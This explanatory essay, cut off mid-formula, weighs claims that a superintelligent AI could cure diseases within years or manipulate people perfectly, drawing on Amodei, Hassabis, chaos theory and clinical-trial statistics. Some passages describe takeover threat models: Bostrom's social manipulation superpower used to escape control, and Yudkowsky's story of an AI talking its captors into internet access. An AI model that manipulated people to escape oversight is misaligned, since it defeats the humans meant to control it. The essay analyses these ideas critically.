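# Could a superintelligent AI cure incurable diseases quickly or manipulate people perfectly?

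## The two claims and what they would require

A superintelligent AI is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. Writers often claim that one could cure now-incurable diseases within years or even weeks, and that it could talk anyone into anything. A cure has to work in living bodies, and somebody has to check that it does, while influence has to work on human minds through whatever channel reaches them. An AI might well have one ability and lack the other. Versions of each claim also vary greatly in strength, and people arguing about a claim often have different versions in mind.

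### Curing disease: who promised what

The best-known promise comes from Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that AI would "compress the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over 50 to 100 years into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. That five-to-ten-year period starts when "powerful AI" (discussed below) arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. He was open to a larger speed-up over the same period, but he was "very skeptical" of a century's progress in a single year and rejected the idea that the world would change within seconds or days.

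Amodei has since repeated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. According to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025), he spoke at Davos in January 2025 of 100 years of progress in five or ten years and called a doubled lifespan "not at all crazy". His boldest wording came on 10 November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reported that line along with his proviso, "if we do this right", which applied to the wider "age of miracles" he hoped for.

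The essay and the video give roughly the same dates but predict different outcomes. The essay, written in 2024, imagines its whole list of advances arriving in seven to twelve years if AI develops fast, between 2031 and 2036. Amodei expected cancer deaths and new cases to fall by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers persisting. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse, so people who already had the disease in 2036 might still be living with it. He listed heart disease under "improved treatment".

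Amodei had sounded more cautious between the essay and the video. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* recounts that in July 2026 he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. In August he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that only curing it would win people over. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, considered the remark in light of the share listing, then weeks away. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reported that he again spoke of a century of progress in a decade, but cautioned that clinical trials still take time. The investor video is the outlier, and Amodei made it for an audience he had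 every reason to impress, so the essay is a better statement of what he thinks and a fairer one to test.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has made a similarly strong claim. In an April 2025 interview, he said the end of disease was within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. His figures, however, were only for drug design. He said designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut that "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". A newly designed drug has not yet been shown to cure anything. In his own post about the interview, he gave no date and wrote that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease", though ETV Bharat quoted the post under the headline *AI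 Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. In February 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that moving drug discovery from the laboratory bench into computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff where he is attempting this, then had cancer drugs in preclinical tests and none in patients. NDTV reported that drug-company executives dismiss such timelines.

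### Moving minds

The second claim has an older and more theoretical source. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and social manipulation. An AI could use the last "for escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging desired courses of action". Bostrom defined these powers relative to other agents, so an AI with the social manipulation superpower would be far better at manipulation than anyone else but could still fail quite often.

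Amodei also makes a version of this claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns that much more powerful models would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He is describing an AI that is part of a person's daily life, learns about that person and influences them over months or years, perhaps on behalf of a ruler who wants loyalty. That would give the AI far more opportunity to influence someone than a stranger has in a single conversation.

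### Powerful AI is the weaker assumption

Amodei's two predictions concern what he calls powerful AI, which falls short of superintelligence. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would have every tool that a person working remotely has and could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

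A superintelligence would make even those geniuses look slow or limited. It could presumably do anything powerful AI could do, and perhaps more. So a good argument that a country of geniuses could not cure Alzheimer's in ten years would leave open whether a superintelligence could. Bostrom's argument is about superintelligence. Hassabis, in CBS News' account, did not tie his forecast about disease to any defined system.

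### What counts as a cure, and what counts as manipulation

A cure removes a disease for good. The patient stops taking the medicine and the illness does not come back, as when antibiotics clear up bacterial pneumonia. Treatment is broader and includes anything that helps. Insulin keeps people with type 1 diabetes alive for decades, but they still have diabetes. In remission, the signs of a disease shrink or vanish, but the disease may return. If doctors can find no cancer cells in a leukaemia patient, the patient is in remission, but the doctors cannot tell that day whether the patient is cured or will relapse two years later. This is a problem for any promise of cures within weeks.

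Prevention differs from all of these, and it makes up a good part of Amodei's 2024 list. He hoped that today's children would grow up to hear of disease the way people now hear of scurvy, smallpox and plague. Vaccination rather than a cure ended smallpox, and a disease can disappear even if doctors still can't help anyone who catches it.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines useful terms for discussing influence. Persuasion appeals to someone's thinking or decision-making in a way the person can in principle resist. Manipulation is covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is a form of manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Coercion is a more direct kind of influence and does not count as persuasion.

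A chatbot's operator might want it to get a man to move his savings into a certain fund. If the chatbot lays out the fund's fees and past returns, which he can look up, it persuades him with reasons. If it knows that he has been lonely and frightened about money since his divorce, and invents a midnight deadline, it manipulates him. If it threatens to send his private messages to his employer unless he moves the money, it coerces him. Because threats can also be made in conversation, showing that an AI talked someone into something isn't enough to show manipulation. Successful blackmail shows that the AI has damaging information, but isn't evidence that it can manipulate people.

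Jones and Bergen concede that there may often be no clear line between giving reasons and manipulating. Someone who picks only the true facts that suit their case is doing some of both. Their definition of persuasion also implies, though they don't say so, that if people can in principle resist persuasion, a technique nobody could ever resist would not be persuasion. It would be closer to a drug or an electrode. Taken literally, the claim that an AI could talk anyone into any belief or act means that words can have that kind of effect.

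### Four strengths of each claim

| Step | Cures | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster drug candidates | Better than average people |
| 2 | More cures per year | Better than the best people |
| 3 | Most diseases cured within a decade | Able to move most people on most matters |
| 4 | Any disease cured within weeks | Perfect manipulation |

On the cure side, finding candidates faster (step 1) requires only better work at the computer and in the laboratory. Hassabis's "months or maybe even weeks" refers to this step. More cures per year (step 2) requires that more of those candidates succeed in patients, or that researchers test more of them at once, but no single cure has to arrive sooner. Suppose researchers start ten projects a year, each takes ten years, and one in ten works. Medicine then gains one cure a year. If AI lets them start a hundred a year with the same success rate, medicine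 gains ten cures a year, but the first extra ones appear a decade later. Curing most diseases within a decade (step 3) therefore requires both more cures per year and less time for each, across illnesses with quite unrelated causes. In his essay, Amodei asserts step 2 and, if prevention counts, most of step 3. The investor video includes the step 3 claim for four of the largest groups of illness. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis asserts step 4.

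Steps 1 and 2 of the influence scale rank an AI against human persuaders. An AI could outperform all of them and still barely influence its listeners, if nobody influences listeners much. Step 3 concerns the size of the effect, and it covers actions as well as opinions, including those of people who don't want to be persuaded. Bostrom's superpower implies at least step 2. Amodei's claim about "many (most?) people" is at step 3 and assumes years of contact. Perfect manipulation (step 4) allows no exceptions, so no number of successes could prove that a system is capable of it, and one person who holds out against the system's best efforts would disprove it.

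### How an experiment measures an effect

The evidence for both claims comes largely from randomised experiments. Suppose 1,000 adults take part in a study of a sugar tax. A coin toss decides whether each person spends ten minutes with an AI that argues for the tax or ten minutes chatting with it about gardening. The gardening group is the control, used to estimate what people would have thought anyway. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to ask about. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100.

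If the control group averages 50 and the other group 58, the persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points. Chance can also produce small differences. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers for such scales (a standard deviation of, say, 28 points), chance alone would produce a gap smaller than about 3.5 points in 95 of 100 such experiments. It could therefore easily produce a gap of 2 points but is unlikely to produce one of 8.

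Eight points is an average, so every listener may have shifted by 8 points, or eight in a hundred may have swung from total opposition to total agreement while the rest didn't change. Perfect manipulation would put everybody at 100, an effect of 50 points in this example. To compare the AI with people, researchers add a group that talks to a human persuader. If the human's effect is 5 points and the AI's is 8, the AI is the better persuader, but its effect is still far below 50 points.

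Drug trials work the same way, with a placebo or the existing treatment in place of the chat about gardening. If 60% of patients on a new drug are alive after five years, against 50% in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points. The trial has to follow patients for five years to measure this. Both kinds of experiment test a drug or an AI that already exists, so any conclusion about a superintelligence is an extrapolation.

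### Why people argue about this

People use the cure claim to argue for building advanced AI quickly. If AI would end most disease, each year of delay means the deaths of people it would have saved. The argument is personal for Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. On the day of the listing, he said he hoped that "fewer families miss a cure by just a few years". The strength of the argument depends on how much AI would speed up cures. A year's delay would do enormous harm if AI could end most diseases within a decade, but far less if AI only produced drug candidates faster and they still had to wait for the same trials. That smaller harm would be easier to weigh against the risks of haste.

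In arguments about those risks, the influence claim is one answer to the objection that an AI couldn't take over because it is only software on somebody's servers and can't act physically. If it could manipulate people, they could act for it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), includes the premise that a superintelligence could bring "any resources on earth, including humans, under its control" as a step in an argument that ends in human extinction. Amodei argues more mildly that people already do a great deal on behalf of others whom they have never met. Neither argument requires perfect manipulation. An AI that wanted to get out of a laboratory would only have to persuade someone able to release it, and if one engineer refused, it could try another. Bostrom also lists hacking and money, so his case doesn't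 depend on persuasion alone.

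## What greater intelligence can and cannot replace

Greater intelligence helps a player win more games of chess, but it doesn't make bacteria in a dish grow any faster. How quickly a superintelligence could cure diseases, and how much control it could gain over people, depends on how much of the work is reasoning and how much is waiting for processes that reasoning can't speed up.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

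In economics, the marginal return to something is how much more gets done when you add a little of it and change nothing else. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, and lists five things that could limit the benefit of adding more.

| What holds things up | Example from Amodei | Can intelligence get around it in time? |
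|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Partly: experiments in a dish might replace some on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Partly: an AI could help build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can forecast very far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | Partly: new tools can isolate one process in a cell, but chaotic motion stays hard to forecast |
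| Human constraints | Trial laws, habits and governments are slow to change | Partly: better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

He expects these factors to hold an AI back heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, though he doesn't expect them to disappear. He thinks they would also limit how much an AI gained by making itself even smarter. In biology he worries most about speed, data and complexity, which are closely linked because so much happens in a cell at once that researchers can rarely measure any one effect cleanly.

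A little arithmetic makes his reasoning easier to follow. Take a project that needs n rounds of experiments, each building on the last. Every round involves w years of waiting for cells, animals or patients and t years of human thinking and planning. An AI that thinks s times faster than people finishes the project in

T = n × (w + t/s) years.

If a project needs ten rounds, each with half a year of waiting and half a year of thinking, people finish it in ten years. An AI that thinks 100 times faster needs 5.05 years, and one that thinks infinitely fast needs five, so any further speedup saves almost no time. Better judgement can still help, by choosing more informative experiments (a smaller n) or inventing quicker ones (a smaller w). Amodei expects some of both, but he thinks a certain number of rounds is unavoidable because their results can't be worked out by logic alone. Running many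 projects side by side produces more results per year, but each project still takes just as long (T). That is why he can consider a thousand years of progress in five to ten years possible and still doubt that a century's worth could happen in one.

### Learning from three frames of video

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thinks a superintelligence could learn much more from a small amount of data than people imagine. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, and the 4,194,304 bits form a picture. Physicists conclude that it probably shows objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. The third reveals how the objects accelerate, and after that little in the later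 pictures surprises anyone.

In this story, the senders stand for us, and the humans stand for a superintelligence that is brilliant at both biology and manipulation. The humans discover that the senders are slow and rather dim. They study the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, read their physics papers and solve their version of the protein-folding problem. Then they send somebody in the senders' world money, a plausible story and some vials to mix, and tiny machines assemble themselves from the contents. By then, three days have passed for the senders.

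The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty perfectly chosen bits could therefore pick one theory out of about a million.
2. Human scientists, Einstein included, come nowhere near that limit.
3. The laws of physics are simple enough to guess. Mathematicians may even have the tools ready beforehand, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used.
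4. A fast enough mind could give each observation as much thought as a whole civilisation could in ten years.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

Probability theory shows that one bit can at best halve the possibilities. The assumption that the laws are simple is reasonable for gravity but not for the human liver. The assumption about speed is the most extreme. Humanity does half a billion years of thinking in the senders' three days, which makes it about 60 billion times faster than they are, while Amodei assumes 10 to 100 times human speed. The claim about the apple also had little practical evidence behind it. In the discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a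 commenter who was evidently Yudkowsky refused to count as evidence a program that had found physical laws, calling it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Its makers had told it to look for conserved quantities.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, challenges the idea in its title. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but too weakly for anyone to see. In ten seconds, the pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each by about a billionth of a metre (the physicist's estimate is lower still), and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The apples speed up at the same rate and don't visibly drift together, which looks like evidence against any attraction between masses.

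Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. An AI that preferred gravity would have to suppose that something enormously heavy was just out of view. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The physicist also admitted that the apple and grass pictured in the essay were computer graphics, made with code that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

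Probability theory is on the physicist's side here. To compare theories A and B, you take the odds you gave them beforehand and multiply by

P(data if A is true) / P(data if B is true).

If both theories predict the same frames, this ratio is 1 and the frames don't change the odds, however long you think about them. Thinking can improve the starting odds, and one commenter defended Yudkowsky on that ground. Relativity's central equation is short, so a superintelligence might find the theory about as simple as Newton's and keep considering both. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that relativity would be under consideration.

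Medicine usually needs more than analysis of existing data. Suppose brain scans show that patients with more of a certain protein have also lost more neurons. The protein may be killing the neurons, or dying neurons may be releasing the protein. Another thousand scans of the same kind would fit both theories, so somebody has to remove the protein and see whether fewer neurons die.

Yudkowsky grants the principle, saying that a bit carries no information about anything it is not correlated with. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias applied this to manipulation, arguing that a video of a falling rock would reveal nothing about human psychology because any species might have filmed it. An AI that has learned from a large share of everything people have written has far more evidence about human psychology. Lack of data is therefore a weaker obstacle to manipulating people than to curing them,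 since an AI cannot read the results of a drug trial that nobody has run.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Some things stay unpredictable even for someone with good data and the right theory. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, explains that even a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power couldn't do this, because it couldn't measure anything perfectly and small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system.

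Call the error in the first measurement d. After a time t it has grown to about d × e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D, which happens at

T = ln(D/d) / λ.

If the forecaster measures a million times more precisely, the forecast horizon T grows by only ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ. Another millionfold improvement adds the same amount.

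AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* describes a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and stands at least 5 centimetres from the next, and the uncertainty about the ball's path grows about fivefold at every bounce. You lose track of the ball after three or four bounces if you know its starting position to a tenth of a millimetre, and after about twelve if you know it to the width of an atom. This millionfold increase in precision adds fewer than nine bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out doing much better.

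Weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. Errors in forecasting large storm systems double about every three days, so cutting the initial error a millionfold, or by twenty doublings, should add 60 days to a forecast. But Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds faster still. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest patch of air in their model, they gain less forecast time than they did from the previous halving. In his example, a seven-day forecast stretches to 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) days, which comes to 14 even with infinitely small patches. When he wrote, nobody had rigorously proved that the equations of fluid flow impose such a limit.

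Averages are often predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Oxford on a particular day next July, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in July. Heninger and Johnson agree, and add that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, although in messier systems the statistics can also shift unpredictably. This matters for medicine because a drug has to help most of the patients who take it, which doesn't require making each molecule's path predictable.

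Chaos could limit an AI's ability to control someone by making their brain activity hard to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gathers evidence of chaos in nervous systems from sea slugs to people. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the state of the brain doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a millionfold better measurement would extend a forecast by six to ten seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of healthy brains show chaos or only noise.

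*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that an AI couldn't rehearse its lines on an exact simulation of its victim, or say one sentence that changed a listener's tone of voice and so set off a long chain of events ending in the AI's victory. That seems right, and a commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* remarked that it would be crazy to expect anyone to forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead. But few manipulators need such forecasts. A swindler can use a story about his sick child without knowing which of the listener's neurons will fire.

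### Steering instead of forecasting

Good pinball players keep the ball in play for much longer than twelve bounces. AI Impacts explains that they catch it on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. Gwern, a writer quoted in the comments under *You can't predict a game of pinball*, claims that professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

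A comment in the same thread argues that quick corrections can make up for poor forecasts. The superheated gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, but fast, fairly simple control systems hold it in place. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright without any forecasting if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

Steering by feedback can replace long forecasts only where the effects of a treatment show up soon. AI Impacts notes that corrections have to arrive before the error has grown too large, and have to act on the same kind of thing as the disturbance. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor meets both conditions. It doesn't need to predict what the patient will eat, because it gets a new reading every few minutes and adjusts the dose. But someone trying to stop a cancer from returning may wait years to learn whether the treatment worked.

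In conversation, a persuader can see within seconds that an argument has failed and try another. An AI in daily contact with someone would get thousands of chances to adjust. But if chaos in the brain amplifies atom-sized disturbances, controlling someone completely would require corrections of that size inside the skull, which words can't make. AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain is impossible. This is a reason to doubt that manipulation could be literally perfect, but it gives little reason to doubt that an AI could usually get its way.

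Another objection to the chaos argument, made in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, is that if unpredictable systems made planning futile, they would make it futile for people too. People manage by finding the regular parts of the world and relying on them. Showing that a superintelligence couldn't do much better would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the regularity there is, and the continuing progress of science suggests they haven't. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that an AI asked for a plan would choose one that didn't depend on unpredictable events.

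### Problems that are hard to compute

For problems that computer scientists call NP-hard, the time every known exact method needs in the worst case grows extremely quickly as the problem gets bigger, and most experts believe that no fast method exists. If curing a disease required solving a large NP-hard problem exactly, even a superintelligence might never finish.

AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of a great many real proteins well, although the problem had looked intractable. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In one much simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid, and the task is to find the arrangement that brings the most water-avoiding beads together. A string of 100 beads has more than 10^60 possible arrangements, and in the 1990s computer scientists proved that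 the task is NP-hard.

Both are true because the proof concerns the worst case. If the experts are right, no fast method can solve every string of beads exactly, but most strings, or the ones that matter, may still be manageable. Real proteins are also a special selection. Cells can't use proteins that take too long to fold, so evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, rather than searching through all the arrangements, and its approximate answers are often good enough. Amodei cites its success, where decades of careful physics modelling had achieved much less, as a proof of principle for AI in biology, though from a narrow tool in a narrow field. It also illustrates his point about data.

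A problem's hardness is a more serious obstacle when someone has deliberately made the problem hard, as the designers of encryption do. Nobody designed diseases to be hard to cure, though a tumour that evolves resistance to drugs can seem designed that way.

More abstract limits have even less to do with medicine. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove every truth about arithmetic. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) combines his theorem with chaos to derive that a computer program can't in general work out how far ahead it can predict. A program with this limit could still cure cancer. Gödel's theorem also applies to the mathematics that human biologists use, and there is no known case of it delaying a drug.

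### Room for large speed-ups

An AI can't be omniscient, and it can't find a reliable cure when nobody has collected the data needed to tell the right theory from the wrong ones. But it could speed up biology tenfold without doing either. Amodei bases his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on the idea that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks smarter researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often, and many don't depend on one another, so an AI could pursue those at the same time.

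His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, because biologists do seem to have been missing an idea. They had known since the 1980s about the natural version, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. His other evidence is weaker. He sees skill in the fact that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, but a successful scientist also attracts more money and better students. People also remember the neglected ideas that turned out well, and nobody has counted the ones that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory.

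Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that a far more capable AI would find no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. In the formula above, this would mean that both the number of rounds and the wait in each could fall a long way. No general argument rules that out, but that doesn't establish when it would happen. Finding out whether patients will be alive in five years takes five years, unless someone finds a quicker measurement that reliably predicts the answer, and showing that it does also takes data.

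## How long it takes to prove a cure

A drug typically takes about ten years to go from its first test in a person to approval, and most drugs fail before then. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for drug companies and sells data on them, gives ten years as the median for 2025. IQVIA's figure was 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), so the 2025 increase reversed two years of improvement. How much of that decade a superintelligence could save depends on what takes up the time.

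### From target to approval

Suppose a company wants to stop scar tissue from building up in patients' lungs. Its researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. They look for a molecule that blocks this protein, alter it until it lasts long enough in the body to work, and test it in animals for other effects. With traditional methods, getting from a target to a drug ready for safety tests takes four to six years, according to Santoro (2026), a commentary on investment in AI drug discovery.

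Then the company tests the drug in people. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, phase 2 up to several hundred patients and phase 3 between 300 and 3,000, according to figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. If the results are good, the company applies for approval and the regulator reviews the data.

About 67 of every 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. The pass rates below come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. The durations come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020.

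| Stage | Length | Drugs that enter | Share that pass | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 1,000 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 470 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 132 | 55% | 72 |
| Review | 1.3 years | 72 | 92% | 67 |

Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. A molecule can block its protein perfectly and do nothing for the disease, and sometimes researchers don't find this out until phase 3. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 phase 3 trials in which 54% of the drugs failed, and 57% of those failed because they didn't work well enough. Better chemistry doesn't help when acting on the target does nothing for the disease. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that small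 companies' AI-enabled drugs now pass phase 1 unusually often but do no better than others in phase 2.

Estimates differ on which trial phases drugs fail in but roughly agree on the overall success rate. The FDA's approximate pass rates for the three phases are 70%, 33% and 25 to 30%, which multiply to 6 or 7%. The overall rate has also changed over time. According to Chancellor (2024), a 2014 study found that 10.4% of drugs entering phase 1 reached the market, the source of the common "one in ten" figure.

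The durations above are for drugs that succeeded, and unsuccessful drugs don't always fail sooner. *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* found that multiple sclerosis drugs took a median of nine years from the first animal study to reach approval, and eleven years to fail in the clinic.

### What the waiting is for

Proving a cure takes time partly because researchers have to wait for the disease to progress, the drug to act and any late side effects to appear. A trial also needs enough patients, and enough of them have to fall ill or recover, before researchers can rule out chance. The rest of the time is spent raising money, finding patients, signing up hospitals and getting through review.

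In a Chinese trial of rentosertib, a pill for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Each patient takes the pill or a placebo for one year, because lungs scar slowly. The trial needs about 320 patients because lung function varies from person to person. Most of the remaining two years or so is presumably spent recruiting patients, about seven at each of 47 centres, and checking the data. If every patient could start on the same day, the trial might take little more than a year.

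The biological wait varies a lot between diseases. In trials of a new psoriasis pill, researchers could count how many patients had clear skin after 16 weeks. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia may take years, because enough people in the control group must first develop it. Late side effects can take even longer to appear. Some chemotherapy drugs damage the heart years after treatment ends, and even close monitoring in the first month won't identify everyone who will be affected.

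Institutional delays are large and have recently grown. The median time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes this largely to the number of cancer trials. The gaps between one trial and the next, when companies decide whether to continue, raise money and set up the next study, also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). IQVIA sells services meant to shorten such delays, so it has a reason to stress them. But the FDA says phase 1 takes "several months", while the table gives 2.3 years, which also suggests that much of the time falls outside the trials themselves.

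Regulatory review is a fairly small part of the time it takes to develop a drug. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found a median review time of six months for a set of cancer drugs. Regulators have much more influence over the length of the trials, because they decide what evidence a company has to provide. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, which can accept a quicker measurement in place of the outcome that matters, drugs tend to finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that the cancer drug adagrasib, which went through this and two other programmes for speeding up development, spent 2.9 years in clinical development. The median for rare-disease drugs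 like it was 7.2 years.

Choosing the right patients may save time too. Cancer drugs developed with a personalised strategy spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. When a trial includes only people whose tumours have the fault a drug attacks, the benefit is larger and easier to detect. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the personalised drugs may also have been better. An AI could help shorten trials by improving our knowledge of which patients a drug is likely to help.

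### Faster cures and more cures

Take a programme that lasts 12 years, with 5 for discovery and laboratory work, 6 for trials and 1 for review. If an AI did all the discovery and laboratory work instantly, 7 years would remain. The speed-up is

12 / 7 ≈ 1.7.

This is already generous, since the laboratory work also includes waiting for cells and animals. An AI that started on 1 January 2030 and designed all its drugs that day would get its first approvals in 2037. With IQVIA's figure of ten years for trials and review, the first approvals would come in 2040.

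Suppose the AI also chooses much better targets, so that 50% of drugs succeed in trials instead of 10%. A company that starts testing 20 drugs a year would then get 20 × 0.5 = 10 approvals a year instead of 20 × 0.1 = 2. If these drugs are cures, the company produces five times as many cures a year, but each one still takes seven years.

Norstella found that 6.7% of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market, so even perfect choices of which drugs to test could raise approvals only about 15-fold from the same number of trials. If Amodei's tenfold speed-up of biology meant ten times as many approvals from the same number of trials, 67% of drugs entering phase 1 would have to reach the market. That rate would be astonishing today, but it isn't absurd for a system that understood disease far better than anyone does now. Running more trials would raise approvals further, but would require more patients,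 doctors and hospitals.

A better success rate can also shorten the wait for a cure for a particular disease, even if each drug takes as long to test as before. Suppose researchers try one drug at a time, and each failure becomes clear at the end of phase 2, about six years after the first human test. If each drug has a 10% chance of success, they can expect nine failures, taking 54 years, before they start testing one that works. If the chance is 50%, they can expect one failure, taking six years. The real wait for common diseases is much shorter than 54 years because researchers test many drugs at once. But decades can still pass without a cure if they keep choosing the wrong targets, and much better judgement would help most in those cases.

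The 12-year example also starts only when a company picks a target, and by then other scientists have often worked on the underlying biology or technology for decades. *Timelines of translational science* traced new drugs back to the beginning of the technology behind them and found a median of 29 years from there to the first clinical trials, and 36 years to the first approval. The trials took a median of eight years. If an AI could do everything before the trials instantly, the 36 years would become about eight, making the process 4.5 times as fast. It couldn't do all of that by thinking, since much of the time went on experiments. Still, some of those years may have been lost because nobody had the right idea, as with CRISPR.

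### How many patients a trial needs

A trial of a very effective drug can be much smaller than a trial of a slightly useful one. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain heart condition have a heart attack each year, and a new drug cuts this to 5%. Write p₁ for the yearly rate in the control group and p₂ for the rate in the group that takes the drug. A standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

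n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The number 7.85 reflects how sure the researchers want to be. It gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. With these rates,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430 patients per group.

If the drug is a true cure and nobody who takes it has a heart attack, p₂ is zero and

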